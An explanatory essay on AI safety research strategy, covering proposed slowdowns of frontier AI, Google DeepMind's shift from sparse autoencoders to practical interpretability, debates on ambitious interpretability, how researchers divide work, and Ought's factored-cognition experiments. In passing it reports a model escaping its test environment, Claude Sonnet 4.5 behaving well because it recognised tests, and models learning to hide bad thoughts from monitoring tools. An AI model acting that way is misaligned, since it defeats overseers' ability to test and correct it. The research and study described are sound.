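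Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a shorter slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that he wanted the time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that a slower pace was needed.

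Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. That may be true of research that relies on experiments with the latest models. Agent foundations research doesn't depend on them in the same way, and an extra year in 2023 could have helped it about as much as an extra year could now.

If AI is two years away, a slowdown of a year or two might be enough to finish an agenda that needs three years, but it would provide 3–7% of the time required for one that needs thirty.

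The slowdowns companies have begun are much shorter. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

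In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated what these measures would achieve. The table compares his median estimates, which are very uncertain, with the lengths of two agendas.

| Slowdown | Delay to dangerous or very capable AI | Share of a 12-year agenda | Share of a 30-year agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days | less than 0.1% | less than 0.1% |
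| A 14-day wait after each new model | about 4 weeks | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A 60–90-day wait after each new model | 3.5–5 months | 2.4–3.5% | 1.0–1.4% |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 8–17% | 3–7% |

For the two waiting periods, the delay is how much later AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive. Lifland assumed that Anthropic would keep the 14-day wait throughout AI's rapid improvement. He generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

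The six-week delay gains so little because other research continues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not stop its smaller experiments. It also says that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Those transfers may matter more than the days gained, since they speed up safety work and slow capabilities work.

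The 14-day wait has a similar effect. According to Tech Trenches, it doesn't apply to alignment, security or safety research, so for two weeks Anthropic's safety researchers can use a new model that its capabilities researchers can't. This is the kind of head start Teixeira's argument requires, but it is short. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody outside the company can check when the training run was originally due to start.

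Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Lifland liked waiting periods but thought making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown". He did not think anyone was a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Because the United States isn't many years ahead of China, he believed a delay that long would probably need an international agreement, and he wanted companies to pause immediately while governments negotiated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

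Part of their disagreement is about how much alignment work remains. Amodei's plan is reasonable if two years of hard work on current models would be nearly enough. If the field needs new concepts that would take humans decades to develop, the plan is reasonable only if AI researchers can develop them in time.

AI would have to make the work go six times as fast to finish the whole lie detector in two extra years, and fifteen times as fast to finish a thirty-year agenda in that time. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, two extra years would produce only four years' worth of work, and serial steps might speed up less.

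### A limit that waits for the research

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to go beyond a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). This limit would have no fixed end date, so if companies kept to it, even a research agenda that needed thirty years could finish in time.

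Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist gave, as one example of a milestone, developing an alternative to the systems that look for bad behaviour in an AI's reasoning steps. A lie detector that reads a model's internal activity might qualify. If it did, the university researcher's work would be among the things the companies were waiting for.

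The proposal doesn't bind any company yet, and Pachocki didn't give a starting level or a date. He suggested basing the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame notes that companies train on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its measured perplexity. Companies would also be free to go past the limit as soon as any method reached the milestone. If another team reached it first with a quicker method, the lie detector would again face a deadline, and it might still be ten years from finished.

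## What did Google DeepMind's interpretability team reject, and what did it leave open?

The lie detector has to find signs of deception among the thousands of numbers a model computes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried two methods on a similar problem, and the sparse autoencoder, in which it had invested heavily, did worse. In March 2025, the team made research on that method a lower priority. In December, it also gave up its older goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks.

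### Two ways to read a model's activity

When a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and a high enough total counts as a detection. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, so a probe for lies needs statements already marked as honest or dishonest. The probe learns whatever pattern separates the two groups, and researchers don't have to understand it.

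A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's internal activations into features without needing labels. Researchers then work out what each feature means by reading the texts that activate it. Many hoped that each feature would match a concept the model actually uses. That would let them look for a feature that represents deception, and perhaps find concepts they hadn't thought to look for.

It is hard to tell how well an SAE works because nobody has a list of the model's real concepts to compare its features with. Smith and colleagues therefore tested SAEs on a task that matters outside interpretability, detecting prompts from users who intend harm. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features has fewer opportunities to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples than a probe that uses every number.

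### Detecting harmful intent

The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters. The team took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, it disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play a character, and put harmful-sounding text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in it. The correct answer depended on what the user wanted, even if a jailbreak had worked and the model was willing to help.

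The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 1,014 more of the same kind and on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that hadn't appeared in training. The unfamiliar set matters more, because a company monitoring its users has to catch tricks they invent after it trains the monitor.

Linear probes that used all of the model's activations were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't classify the training examples well. With about 20 features, a probe did well on the familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected SAEs to help most.

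The team also checked whether the SAEs had done poorly because it had trained them on general text instead of conversations. Extra training on chats closed about half the gap. The team then rebuilt the model's activity from the SAE's features alone and trained an ordinary linear probe on the rebuilt version. This probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activity, so the SAE had probably discarded information needed for the task.

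Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs did worse. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could not have captured one and the linear probe was combining many other concepts. It is also possible that the model has the concept and the SAE failed to capture it. Only the second explanation would mean that the SAE was defective, but under either one it was unsuitable for this task.

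The SAEs helped in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless collections differed in formatting, for example in how often a prompt ended with a bracket. A probe could have scored well just by detecting brackets, so the team removed these differences before comparing the methods. Removing them may have made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have relied on the brackets and failed on unfamiliar prompts. The team thought it could probably have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

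These results give the university researcher reason to try a linear probe on her labelled data first, because it takes little compute and may be enough. She could still use an SAE to check whether the lies in her dataset differ from the honest statements in some irrelevant way, such as length.

### What the March verdict said

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly at different kinds of probing, at making models forget things, and at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The few clear successes mostly came from narrow or contrived settings. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, finding useful tasks where they beat simpler methods should not be so hard.

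The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being, mainly because SAEs now seemed unlikely to transform interpretability. The hope that they would had been the best justification for the field's large investment in them. The team didn't think everyone should stop this research, and it kept SAEs as a tool for exploring strange behaviour in models and debugging datasets.

The verdict also suggests that SAEs might fail in principle. One hope had been that they would recover a definitive set of concepts from inside a model, but the team wrote that it was unclear whether such a set exists. If it doesn't, no improvement to SAEs will find it. An SAE could still be useful if it found an approximate set. The team made no confident claim about what future SAEs could do, because it couldn't be sure which flaws were fixable.

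Researchers had spent much of their effort on SAEs that reproduced a model's activity more accurately with fewer features. The team still wanted to see research into why SAEs fail at practical tasks, and attempts to repair one known flaw at a time. Its example was Matryoshka SAEs, in which a fairly small change to the training method seemed to have substantially reduced two such flaws. Someone with a promising repair in mind could reasonably take the verdict as encouragement.

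Marks, who had thought that some of the evidence should count against interpretability as a whole, also disputed what the probing experiment measured. He argued that even an SAE that divided a model's activity perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar prompts. It would do so only if classifiers also generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he considered the arguments for this fairly weak. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the verdict rested on several kinds of evidence together. The researcher would have been satisfied if SAEs had come a close second, but thought that so wide a gap meant SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

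One of the other negative results has since been challenged. AxBench, a comparison of steering methods, found that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page on Stanford University's website, mentions a paper written in response. According to its title, SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering. If that is right, the general case against SAEs is a little weaker, but the harmful-intent results stand.

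By December, the team was also blaming its own methods, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" while working on SAEs for much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely SAEs reproduced a model's activity, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It thought it would have learned much faster from practical tasks. Poor execution was therefore part of the failure, so an outsider shouldn't count all of that year's work as a competent attempt that failed.

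### From reverse-engineering to practical tasks

Nanda, the team's leader, had lost faith in the larger goal before the December announcement. In July 2025, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin about his change of mind. According to Wiblin, Nanda had once hoped that researchers would fully reverse-engineer AI models, but by then the hope was to pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and use other techniques to fill in the gaps.

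In December, the team said it would instead choose a problem that people need to solve for AGI to go well, then find a task on today's models that measures progress toward solving it, which it calls a proxy task. The team wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model, and develop complicated methods only when the simple ones fail. Nanda said in his talk on the change that researchers fool themselves very easily without an objective task, and that even true discoveries may be useless if the task has nothing to do with the real goal.

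The team's main example comes from Anthropic, where interpretability researchers repaired a test that had stopped working, despite having only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening in the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. The researchers found a pattern in the model's activity associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour returned in about 8% of cases. They got the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind notes that subtracting the pattern might itself cause bad behaviour, but doubts that this happened here.

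A proxy task can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only models that write something like "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. It thinks it would be reasonable to postpone research on lie detection until people have found better examples of models deceiving someone without being trained or told to. If the university researcher follows that suggestion, she would collect such examples before improving her detector.

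### Why the team changed direction

The team gave several reasons for the December change, and they don't all apply to the same people.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability, both its own and other people's. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is more to explain. But the team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment, so it is claiming only that progress has been slow. Outsiders can judge this claim better than MIRI's verdict on its secret work, because much of the failed research is public.

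Comparative advantage was another reason for the team's change of direction, but it doesn't imply that another group should take over the old agenda. The team expects many interpretability researchers elsewhere to share the skills it lists, such as working with a model's internals and testing hypotheses about puzzling behaviour, so it thinks they should also consider changing direction. It says it largely left its special access to unreleased models out of the argument, and adds that simple methods suit outsiders especially well because those methods need less computing power.

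The team also wants its work to pay off within about ten years. It gives enough weight to AGI arriving in two to five years that it particularly values quick results, but it says that tighter feedback loops would matter "even if AGI is 20 years away". In its view, long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and researchers who can check each step learn more from the same effort. If AGI were far off, the team's advice would be less urgent but would still apply. A researcher who expects AGI in thirty years still has to decide whether she can make progress without that kind of feedback.

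Google DeepMind's last reason is that it thinks most interpretability researchers already prefer science driven by curiosity, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good on practical tasks. But it calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants part of the field to continue with basic science.

This reason depends on what other researchers are doing, so it may not always hold. If most interpretability researchers took the advice, another researcher might do more good by returning to reverse-engineering. The team also had little evidence that ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded now, and said this was "pretty hard to tell". An outsider could count the groups still working towards full understanding before relying on this part of the argument.

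### The case for the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher speaking for himself and not his team, defended the older goal that same week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared current methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer a little information, but together they may mislead. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see what the program is doing and may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks real understanding of a network would help in the same way, especially if a model is scheming but behaves like an honest one.

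He also wants knowledge that will still apply when AI changes. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. Google DeepMind's response to this kind of argument is that if the first dangerous systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble today's language models. It adds that it is hard to know which basic science will carry over to a different kind of system. Timelines do matter here, because a researcher who expects AGI in 2045 has more reason to worry that methods designed for today's models will be obsolete by then.

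Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious interpretability already has it. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace the feature's real activity with what the explanation predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also test a circuit, the set of parts they think produces some behaviour, by disabling the rest of the network and seeing whether the behaviour remains.

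His best evidence is that these circuits are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for choosing the right person's name to complete a sentence. It contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total, and the researchers didn't try to explain the network's other main components. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and passed a slightly stricter test. He says people can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

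Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 researchers explained a model that already existed, so comparing their numbers makes the result look more impressive than it is. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, but accepts that it can't itself scale to the most advanced ones. He hopes researchers can produce an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

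They are still a long way from that. Gao reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement.

Gao and Google DeepMind disagree largely about whether better scores on such tests are a sign of useful progress. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work by what it achieves on practical tasks. Its experience with SAEs supports this, because SAE scores improved in 2024 without showing whether SAEs would be useful. Gao's tests are more demanding, since they check whether an explanation can replace part of the model. But a perfect explanation of how a small model completes a sentence wouldn't show that the method can find deception in a large one.

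### Could anyone understand a whole model?

A commenter under *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought people could never fully understand AI systems. The commenter reasoned that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of this detail, and that no person can hold all of it in mind. The DeepMind team had avoided claiming that full understanding was impossible in principle.

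The commenter thought it was also impossible to be certain about one question by looking only at what seems relevant to it, such as whether a model is lying in a particular answer. A person would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the conclusion wrong, which again means accounting for all of the model's detail.

Someone might then settle for answers that aren't certain but are much more reliable than any that practical methods can offer. The commenter had once been more optimistic about this goal, but thought that real networks make it hard to achieve, for example because they can compensate for disabled parts. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call this weaker goal ambitious.

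So the argument counts against full understanding much more than against partial understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* responds to a related claim, that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they become useless to people. Neither claim rules out explaining a small part of a network well enough to repair it. The commenter liked most of the research Gao described and wanted it to continue, but objected mainly to a goal that is probably impossible. A mathematician in the same discussion raised an intermediate possibility, that researchers might explain a model's behaviour on each of many small sets of inputs but never find one explanation that covers them all.

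Gao admits that full understanding "might not even be possible", but thinks researchers should make big bets with big payoffs. In the earlier model's terms, he accepts a low s because he expects a large b. Suppose an ambitious project has a 2% chance of success and a practical one has 20%. The ambitious project is the better choice only if its success would be worth more than ten times as much. These figures are invented, and neither side gives its own estimates.

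Another commenter explained why the benefit might be that large. If developers train a model until an interpretability tool stops reporting bad thoughts, the model may learn to hide those thoughts from the tool, which limits how much developers can rely on practical methods. With a deeper understanding, they might be able to find and correct the cause of the bad behaviour, which might be harder for the model to hide. The commenter thought some ambitious agendas could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. The argument is weaker for someone who expects neither that much time nor useful help from AI.

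### The objection from curiosity

In a comment under Google DeepMind's December post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to the team's reasoning. He argued that people steer themselves away from important discoveries when they choose research by its likely impact and ask for results within ten years. In his view, open-ended curiosity often drives scientific breakthroughs, and it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important ones will help. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them.

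Rohin Shah, who had co-written the March verdict, replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that people can substantially reduce the risks of AI without first understanding intelligence deeply. Ngo answered that he didn't think deep understanding was strictly necessary, but he thought engineering without it would need luck to work and could also do harm. He considered mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations almost the only parts of AI safety that seemed reliably good, so he was sorry to see interpretability researchers become less ambitious.

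Famous discoveries can't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because nobody remembers the curious people who found nothing. Another commenter said curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries safety researchers, so they hesitated to recommend more of it.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case to Ngo's, using the example of Galileo. In 1609, Galileo showed the Venetian Senate how his telescope could reveal distant ships, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau thinks interpretability has a similar opportunity to study what thinking is, since AI is the first other example of intelligence that people can take apart. Lie detection is among his lab's interests, but he doesn't consider it the most important.

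A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had long struggled with the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and edited his essay. The corrected story is closer to the DeepMind team's advice, which allows researchers to follow their curiosity if they start somewhere promising. Bau's goal is broader than the team's. Someone who studies networks mainly to learn about minds can accept everything the team says about preparing for AGI and still choose different research.

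The practical disagreement is about how long exploratory research should continue before it has to produce something. The team aims to see signs of progress within two weeks. If a project reaches its time limit without leading to a proxy task, the team recommends extending it only once. It concedes that this might make it miss breakthroughs, and that its members disagree about how much basic science to do. It also describes a less restricted project, in which researchers supervised by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, with no definite goal, before they found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. That gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to jailbreak. Lindsey finds practical tasks useful for checking a discovery, but not very helpful while he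 is looking for one.

Google DeepMind attributes the success of Lindsey's team to early access to new models and unusually good judgement about what to explore, and doubts that most readers have either. So a student working alone on an old public model probably needs a time limit more than Lindsey does.

Practical tasks can also distort which research survives. A later critique of the December post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, points out that interpretability researchers have to do the extra work of studying a model's internals while competing with people who skip it. Projects continue if they score well, whether or not anyone understands the model better afterwards. The critique argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the score. Under the DeepMind team's rules, a researcher can still pursue understanding, because her proxy task can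 be to predict what a model will do when she changes something inside it. But she has to find a prediction she can test soon, which is hardest early in the long projects that Ngo and Gao want to protect.

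## When an agenda does not suit one group, who should take it up?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved to practical tasks while Leo Gao's team at OpenAI kept trying to understand whole networks. Both teams may have chosen well, because the same work can be worth one group's time but not another's.

### Better at both kinds of work

Suppose group A can produce 6 units of theory in a year, or 12 units of applied work such as testing unreleased models. Group B can produce 5 units of theory or 4 of applied work.

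| Group | Theory in a full year | Applied work in a full year | Applied work given up per unit of theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

Group A is better at both theory and applied work, but group B has the comparative advantage in theory and should do it. If each group splits its year equally between the two, together they produce 5.5 units of theory and 8 of applied work. If B does only theory and A spends a twelfth of its year on it, they still produce 5.5 units of theory, but applied work rises from 8 units to 11.

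If A leaves theory, that shows only that A values a unit of theory at less than 2 units of applied work. B should take up the theory if it values a unit at more than 0.8 units of applied work. If B values it at only half a unit, B should do applied work too, even though A does applied work three times as fast.

B's contribution may also become more valuable when A leaves. If both groups had been doing theory, A's departure would cut the field's output from 11 units a year to 5, and B could take on easy questions that A would otherwise have answered first.

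### Spreading researchers over rival approaches

Comparative advantage helps decide who should do which work, but not how many people should do each kind. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued that a scientific community can do better when its members don't all follow the most promising line. He imagined chemists who all use X-ray photographs to look for the structure of a molecule, because they agree that this is more likely to work than building toy models. But only the toy models would have worked, so the chemists still haven't found the structure.

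In his simplest version, n researchers using a method succeed with probability

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited people, and k measures how quickly the chance rises as people join.

For example, ten researchers might have two rival ideas for a lie detector, at most one of which is right. With n people working on it, the better idea has a 0.6(1 − 0.5^n) chance of succeeding, and the other has a 0.3(1 − 0.5^n) chance. Since both can't succeed, the chance that one of them does is the sum of their chances.

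| Researchers on the better idea | Researchers on the other idea | Chance that one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.30 |

The tenth person on the better idea adds less than 0.001 to its chance of success, whereas the first person on the other idea adds 0.15. Even if the weaker idea could never have more than a 1% chance, the first person to try it would add 0.005, so one of the ten should still work on it. In general, Kitcher found that splitting a community makes sense when it has many researchers, when extra people quickly raise a method's chance of success, or when the methods are about equally promising.

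A researcher can therefore have a good reason to work on an idea she expects to fail. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could be large enough to move continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology benefited. He also thinks Joseph Priestley did chemistry no harm by continuing to defend the mistaken theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston.

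Ambition can spread researchers across methods without anyone planning it. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of a prize, a scientist may improve her odds by leaving a crowded method for a less promising one. The ten researchers would end up divided seven and three, which is almost as good as the best split.

### When one successor isn't enough

In that example, the first person on an idea always adds the most. Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until enough people work on them. Suppose the weaker idea needs four people to reach its full 0.3 chance. On his curve for such cases, the first person adds about 0.05, the second and third about 0.10 each, and the fourth about 0.05.

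The university researcher adds 0.10 if she joins two people already working on the idea, but only 0.05 if they leave before she arrives. In this case, a group's departure makes her contribution less valuable.

Ambition doesn't help much here either. If all ten researchers use the better idea, each has a 0.06 chance of the prize. Someone who left alone would have a chance of just under 0.05, so nobody would go first. Two people who left together would have 0.075 each. Kitcher's solution is for several people to "jump ship together", for instance when the head of a laboratory takes the whole staff along. A funder who wants to revive an abandoned agenda could similarly fund a team of four from the start, instead of giving one person a grant and hoping others follow.

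### Stubbornness and credit

The scientists in Kitcher's model know how many people use each method and how likely it is to work. Real researchers have to learn this as they go, partly from each other, and might all drop a good method after some bad early results.

Zollman (2009) modelled this kind of community in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* and found two ways to keep researchers divided between methods: limit what they hear about each other's results, or start them with beliefs so extreme that they are slow to change their minds. If both are used at once, researchers may stay divided indefinitely and never settle on the better method. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he says people should disagree long enough that they "do not discard theories too quickly", but not so long that they never converge.

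A stubborn researcher may therefore be a good person to take up an abandoned agenda, as long as she keeps reading other people's results. Zollman's other option, reducing communication, is less safe, since other philosophers have argued that it is bad advice for real communities.

Researchers may not need to be stubborn to help their field. *Better than Best* found in simulations that groups whose members switched to a randomly chosen solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one. A researcher who leaves a failing project may therefore help the field more by taking up the second most promising alternative than by joining everybody else at the first.

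The way scientists get credit can also discourage them from taking over old work. Michael Strevens, building on Kitcher, defended the custom of giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, because it encourages scientists to spread out efficiently across projects. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that it also discourages them from repeating each other's work. Someone who takes over an abandoned agenda may have to start by repeating the first group's experiments to find out whether they failed because the idea was bad or because the group made mistakes. This could take a year and earn little credit.

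### When B can't fill the gap

B can have the comparative advantage in theory and still produce very little of it. If B were ten times less productive, it could make 0.5 units of theory or 0.4 of applied work in a year. It would still give up only 0.8 units of applied work for each unit of theory. But if A left, the most theory the field could produce in a year would fall from at least 6 units to 0.5. If the field needed 3 units within a year, A would have to do some of the work, however much applied work it gave up. A field is in this situation when nobody outside the departing group has the necessary skills.

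B may also have depended on A. Perhaps it could produce 5 units of theory only because A shared data or computing power, and can produce just 1 without them. B would then give up 4 units of applied work for each unit of theory, twice what A gives up, so A now has the comparative advantage in theory. For the lie detector, the university researcher should ask whether she can study the lies that matter in models she can download. If they appear only in a company's unreleased models, she needs the company to keep giving her access after its own team stops.

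Researchers who leave a well-known group can lose its funding, as Abram Demski found when he left MIRI and had to look for his own. Even groups with a good record can find it hard to raise money. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) contains an argument much like Kitcher's. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and was then also doing interpretability research, wrote that most interpretability work was closely correlated with what the leading AI companies were doing. It thought an organisation outside those companies should improve and challenge the field's methods, and it wanted to be that organisation. It was still looking for a large funder for this, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising.

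Apollo Research was also developing a way to split a network's parameters, rather than its activity, into simple parts. Lee Sharkey, who led its interpretability work, has since moved to Goodfire, where his team has worked on related methods, according to his MATS profile, *Lee Sharkey*. An outsider should find out where an agenda's researchers went before concluding that nobody is working on it.

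Finally, the agenda may have been crowded. If eight people are working on the weaker lie-detector idea and three leave, its chance of success falls by less than 0.01. If only three are working on it and all of them leave, the chance falls by 0.26.

It can be hard to tell how crowded an agenda is, because people use the same name for different work. Nguyen and Barnett (2026), neither of whom works on alignment, claim in *PSA* that almost nobody does. They distinguish ambitious alignment research from making current models behave well, which might contribute to it. They also mention people who align the next generation of models in the hope that those models will help align later ones. The university researcher should therefore count the people likely to do the experiments she has in mind, whatever they call their field.

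### How "not for us" becomes advice to everyone

A group that leaves an agenda because its own strengths suit other work is making a claim only about itself, unless it also recommends what the marginal researcher, the next person to join the field, should do. Google DeepMind made such a recommendation when it called on more researchers "who share our goals", in industry and universities, to take up practical interpretability.

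The team's advice is right for someone only if she shares its goals, agrees with it about how much each kind of work achieves towards them, and would give up a similar amount of one kind to do the other. If A told everyone to do applied work and B followed the advice, B would give up 5 units of theory for 4 units of applied work. That would be a good exchange only for someone who thinks a unit of applied work is worth more than a unit of theory.

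Advice like this can also go out of date quickly. When eight of the ten researchers are working on the better lie-detector idea, it makes sense to tell someone to move to the other, because one move raises the chance of success from 0.82 to 0.86. If all eight move, the chance falls to 0.30. A group giving such advice would help readers by saying roughly how many people it wants to move.

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update accepted that promoting international cooperation to gain time might clearly be MIRI's best option, given its comparative advantages. But for people trying to reduce AI risk in general, the commenter didn't think this was obviously better than research on copying human minds into computers. Even the claim about MIRI was open to dispute, as Lisa Thiergart's dissent showed.

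### Ought's move from experiments to a product

Ought, a nonprofit that wanted AI to help people reason well, spent several years studying factored cognition, which means breaking a hard question into small ones that different people or machines can answer separately. If it works, people could supervise an AI's reasoning by checking one step at a time, even when they can't judge the whole answer.

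Ought tested the idea on human participants, without machine learning. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, published in January 2020, reports mixed results. Participants could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones by looking for implausible steps. But they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method "brittle" even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected better results from more varied arguments and evidence, larger trees of questions and different instructions.

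Ought finished these experiments at the end of 2019 and began to build Elicit, which was first a forecasting tool and later an assistant for finding and analysing research papers. In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought explained that good reasoning could become abundant only through automation, because "human work is too expensive". It still described factored cognition as unproven, and hoped to use Elicit to test ways of safely handing over thinking to machines.

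In August 2022, someone asked Ought why it was building a product instead of working directly on alignment. Ought replied that it was good for "different teams to pursue different approaches", and that the choice depended a lot on the problem and on "team fit". Its staff liked building things. Its research also needed people who cared about good reasoning and had hard problems to apply it to, and a product could attract them. Ought doubted it would have built a product if it had been working on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

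These reasons for building a product don't explain why the experiments ended. The mixed results may have played a part. Owain Evans, who was on Ought's board by 2023, announced the findings on LessWrong, where a reader later asked what had happened and what it implied about whether factored cognition could work. An outsider who knew only that Elicit suited the team couldn't answer those questions.

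When someone asked in 2022 whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Ought replied, "Outside of Elicit, not sure", then named researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in working on it. Their interest alone doesn't show that anyone took over the human experiments.

Elicit continued the idea with AI models in place of human participants. To find out whether a medical trial was double-blind, for example, Elicit might split the question into smaller ones until a model only has to check whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. In September 2023, Ought (2023) turned Elicit into a separate company, sold it the intellectual property and transferred most of the staff. In *Radically Better Reasoning*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Elicit's founders were still explaining how they supervise the process of reasoning.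 So work on the agenda continued after the experiments ended, but it was largely done by the same people. Anyone outside who wanted to return to human participants would have Ought's published list of improvements to try, but would probably have to work without most of the team that had run the experiments.

Ought left more for others when it gave up a smaller project, a software library for forecasting called Ergo. It had decided that a lack of good research and reasoning held forecasters back more than a lack of software did. Ought still thought further work on Ergo would be valuable, and had released it under a licence that lets people do almost anything with it. One of its staff also offered to spend a few hours explaining what the team had learned if a successor attracted five or more regular users.

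## What would show that an agenda cannot work however long anyone tries?

Finding the right successor for an abandoned agenda is useful only if somebody could reach its goal. Some groups and critics claim that nobody could. They might support this with a mathematical proof, a specific obstacle that defeats the methods tried so far, or a long record of failure. Only a proof can establish that a goal is impossible, and it covers no more than the exact statement proved.

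### A theorem about every possible program

Several writers have used Rice's theorem (1953) to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI is aligned. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "never outputs a negative number". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume that someone has already written a judge, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They call an AI aligned if the judge accepts its output for every possible input.

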